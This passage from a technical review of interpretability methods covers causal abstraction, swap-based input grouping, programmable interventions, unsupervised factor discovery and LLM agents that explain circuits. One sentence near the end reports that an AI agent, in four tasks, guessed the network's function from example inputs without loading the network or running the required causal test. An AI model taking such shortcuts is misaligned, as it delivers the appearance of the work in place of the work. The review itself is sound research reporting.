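where $F_V^{\,j}$ is the variable's usual mechanism and $\varnothing$ means that the variable is inactive. In the paper's illustration, the combined model computes $a + b$ first when $a$ is at most 3, computes $b + c$ first when $a$ is from 4 to 6, and computes the total in one step when $a$ is larger.

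If $M^k$ is the trivial model, the strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that it explains in some other way:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_k|}{\text{number of possible inputs}}.$$

Strength and faithfulness, measured here by IIA, trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial model guarantees an IIA of 1 but gives a strength of 0, while assigning every input to the $a + b$ model gives a strength of 1 but makes many swaps fail, so IIA is lower.

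To choose the groups, the team ran swaps between every pair of inputs for each causal model. A pair scored 1 if the swap worked in both directions, 0.5 if it worked in one, and 0 if it worked in neither. They set a minimum IIA and built a group for each causal model. Each group started with the inputs that had the most successful swaps, and they added more as long as the group's average stayed above the minimum. They assigned the largest group to its causal model, then repeated the process with the remaining inputs until no group could meet the minimum. They assigned any inputs still left to the trivial model.

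At layer 7, combined models explained more inputs than any of their component models when the minimum IIA was between 0.9 and 1, and combining all the candidates worked best. When the minimum was 0.8, single models did just as well.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". GPT-2 could work from the inside out, or it could first apply the outer "not" to each part, which turns the example into "$X$ or not $Y$". The team tested candidate variables from both algorithms at layer 10. One combination used the operator in front of $X$ for some inputs and, for others, the value of $X$ after applying both that operator and the outer one. It explained 56 of the 64 possible inputs (88%) at an IIA of 1, although neither variable alone explained half of them. Other combinations reached 75%.

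These results also help interpret the 70% score. When the minimum IIA was 0.8, every candidate explained all 64 inputs by itself, whichever algorithm it came from. For a variable like $X$, half of all swaps insert the value already there, and in half of the others the rest of the expression determines the answer regardless of $X$. A swap that did nothing would therefore agree with the causal model about 75% of the time, so an IIA of 0.7 on this task would be lower than if the swap had no effect.

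Fit does improve at higher thresholds, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 switches between these variables. The team chose the groups using the same swaps that it used to score them, and each group's IIA covers only swaps between its own members. Some inputs could have ended up in a good group by luck, and having more candidate models makes this more likely. A poor alignment could also produce middling scores without any switching. A rule that predicts which variable the network will use for a new input would help, but the procedure produces only a list.

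### Grouping inputs by which swaps succeed

Li and colleagues added such a rule in 2026. Their bucketing method starts with a single causal model and looks for the inputs on which it works:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the causal model.
2. Find an alignment, either with DAS or by swapping the whole activation vector. The method is meant for alignments with a middling IIA.
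3. Run swaps between every pair of inputs in a sample, and link two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group.

The third step relaxes the search in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study of sentence entailment, where a single failed swap kept two inputs out of the same group. Finding the largest group is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues start from each of the ten inputs with the most links, add inputs one at a time, and keep the largest group they find.

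The classifier can use either properties that the researcher chooses, such as which item in a list the question is about, or features from a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, the researcher can test its predictions with new swaps.

### Splitting one variable into two

Li and colleagues first tried the method on the network they had trained to evaluate "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each a test of whether two tokens match or differ. The network was right 99.7% of the time. They deliberately began with a causal model that had only one variable to locate, the final answer. DAS found it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found a weaker match at an earlier token in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

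At the earlier token, the inputs formed two groups, based on whether "$p$ and $q$" was true. When it was false, the answer depended only on $r$. Swaps usually succeeded within each group and failed between them.

We would expect this if the location carries only $r$. For example, if $p$ and $q$ are both true in the base and all three variables are false in the source, swapping in the source's final answer should change the output to "false". But if the swap replaces only $r$, "$p$ and $q$" is still true, so the network outputs "true". If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are independent and each is true half the time, a location that carries only $r$ would have an IIA of 0.81 when tested as the final answer. The observed IIA of 0.78 is close to this, so the fairly high score probably came from finding one part of the answer.

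The team therefore split the answer into two variables, one for "$p$ and $q$" and one for $r$, and repeated the procedure on the first. DAS located that variable almost perfectly at a later token and again found a weaker match elsewhere, this time in layer 5. In one of the groups at the weaker location, $p$ was always false, which led the team to split the variable into $p$ and $q$. These two passes recovered the whole formula and ruled out the equivalent formula, "($p$ or $r$) and ($q$ or $r$)".

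This was an easy case of recovering a formula from its output alone, because the team already knew the truth values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ for every input and could check which of them separated the groups. On an unfamiliar task, a researcher would have to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

A high IIA within a group can also be misleading. Whenever "$p$ and $q$" is true, the final answer is true, so no swap within that group should change it, and even a location that carried no information would have a high IIA. The group in which "$p$ and $q$" is false is a better test because it contains both true and false answers.

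### Lists of people and drinks

The method's test on entity binding used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt contained ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" Gemma answered over 98% of the questions correctly. The causal model had one variable, the group index, and the swaps replaced all the activations at the final token in layer 15.

Among 512 questions, swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The consistent group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the fourth to ninth were in the other group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already tested each place separately and found that lookup by group index fails in the middle of a list. Here the pattern of successful swaps revealed the same division.

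The explanation could be good for those four places even though the overall figure is low. If the questions are spread evenly over the list, only about 16% of all pairs have both questions in the consistent group.

A classifier whose only input was which statement the question was about selected new questions with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of their pairs worked in both directions. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the figures rose to 98% and 97%. The activations therefore seem to contain information about when the index works that the statement's place in the list does not provide. The sizes of the two selections also matter, because a smaller group is easier to keep consistent.

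This group is a stronger test than the logic group in which every answer was true, because it includes questions about four different places, so many of the swaps have to change the answer. But the method found only where the index fails. A researcher would still have to think of the lexical and reflexive signals that models use along with the index.

In a third test, Li and colleagues used the method to diagnose a poor alignment. They looked in Llama-3.1-8B for directions that carry the language spoken in a city but not its country, continent or time zone. The IIA on held-out prompts was 14.3%. Bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and left the other cities in a group with a very low score. They conclude that the directions preserve a few broad language clusters. But every swap within either language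 group replaces a language with itself, so these groups could also appear if the swap usually did nothing.

### Testing a variable without writing an algorithm

Both methods need a task, at least one causal model and an alignment to start. Li and colleagues describe theirs as a structured search over programs rather than automatic interpretation, and they tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. They expect large, consistent groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

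Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, reduce what the researcher has to write. DAS normally runs the causal model to get the correct result of each swap, but training uses only that result, not the steps that produced it. Their method therefore requires only a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for which answer a swap should give.

In one example, the prompt says that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and offers four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the right answer is C. The variable is the position of the right option. The researcher lists the labels in order and specifies that the base prompt should take this position from the source prompt. If the right option is fourth in the source prompt, the model should now answer the base prompt with A. The researcher doesn't have to specify how the model finds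 the right option, or which option is right.

The network supplies the rest. For a prompt $x$ with possible answers $o_1, \ldots, o_k$, the method reads the network's own probabilities and rescales them to sum to one:

$$q_i(x) = \frac{p(o_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid x)}.$$

It then learns directions that transfer these probabilities from the source to the base.

With the same amount of data and training, the method performed about as well as DAS. At one location in Gemma-2-2B, it reached an IIA of 90.8% using randomly paired prompts and the model's own answers, compared with 91.4% using designed pairs and correct answers.

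The method can also follow a network's mistakes, which none of the causal models in the price study could predict. Muratore and Mathis tested it on science questions, about 80% of which Gemma-2-2B answered correctly. The model got the source question wrong in 111 test pairs. After the swap, its answer to the base question followed its wrong answer to the source question in 85.9% of these pairs, compared with 72.1% when the team trained the directions on the correct answers.

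The researcher still has to choose the variable and sometimes also has to solve the task. A test for a carry in 47 + 28 needs a list that contains both 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. Even at the best layer, the IIA for carries was only 46% in Gemma-2-2B and 64% in Llama-3.1-8B. The price task would need a more complicated rule, because changing whether the amount is above the lower bound affects the answer only if the amount is below the upper bound. The researcher would have to supply that second comparison, which is most of the original causal model.

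### Can a program propose the variables?

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the variables without any hypothesis. They assume that neurons influence later neurons only through a small number of hidden factors. Neuron $i$ then influences neuron $j$ exactly when

$$A_{ij} = \bigvee_k \big( Q_{ik} \wedge R_{jk} \big)$$

is 1, where $Q_{ik}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ feeds factor $k$, and $R_{jk}$ is 1 if factor $k$ influences neuron $j$. There can be many ways to break the connections into factors. The team proved that only one is possible, apart from the order of the factors, if every factor has at least one neuron that feeds it alone and at least one that it alone influences.

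They tried this on five small networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, trained to judge whether a number is divisible by 6. A natural algorithm checks divisibility by 2 and by 3. One of the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was much weaker. It scored 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, while unrelated divisors scored at most 0.14.

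The researchers still had to tell the method to look for three factors, and they identified the factors by comparing them with concepts they had thought of in advance. They haven't tested whether changing a factor changes a network's answer as expected, and leave that to later work. They also haven't applied the method to a language model.

Another option is to have a language model propose the hypotheses. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) does this for individual features, using agents that suggest competing explanations and test them on prompts written for the purpose. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) does it for whole circuits. Its system, HyVE, starts with an already identified circuit. For each component, HyVE examines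 the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal with ablations or swaps. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times.

The team used 84 small networks whose algorithms they knew, with 163 components in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the components best, putting 79% in the right one of five categories. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at working out what each network does as a whole, and was right for 83% of the networks. These were early-2026 models, so the results probably understate what current ones could do.

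The stronger models' proposals nearly always fitted their observations, and most failures came in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same tools without HyVE's fixed steps, carried out a causal test in only 15 of 31 tasks. In four others, it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

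Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude got eight of the ten components fully right and the other two partly right. Gemini got only one fully right, and its errors often came from treating activity that correlated with the answer as a cause of it.

The benchmark leaves out the two-name task because the agents might remember the roles that Wang and colleagues published for its heads in 2022. The best-studied circuits are therefore poor tests of whether an agent can find a causal model for itself.
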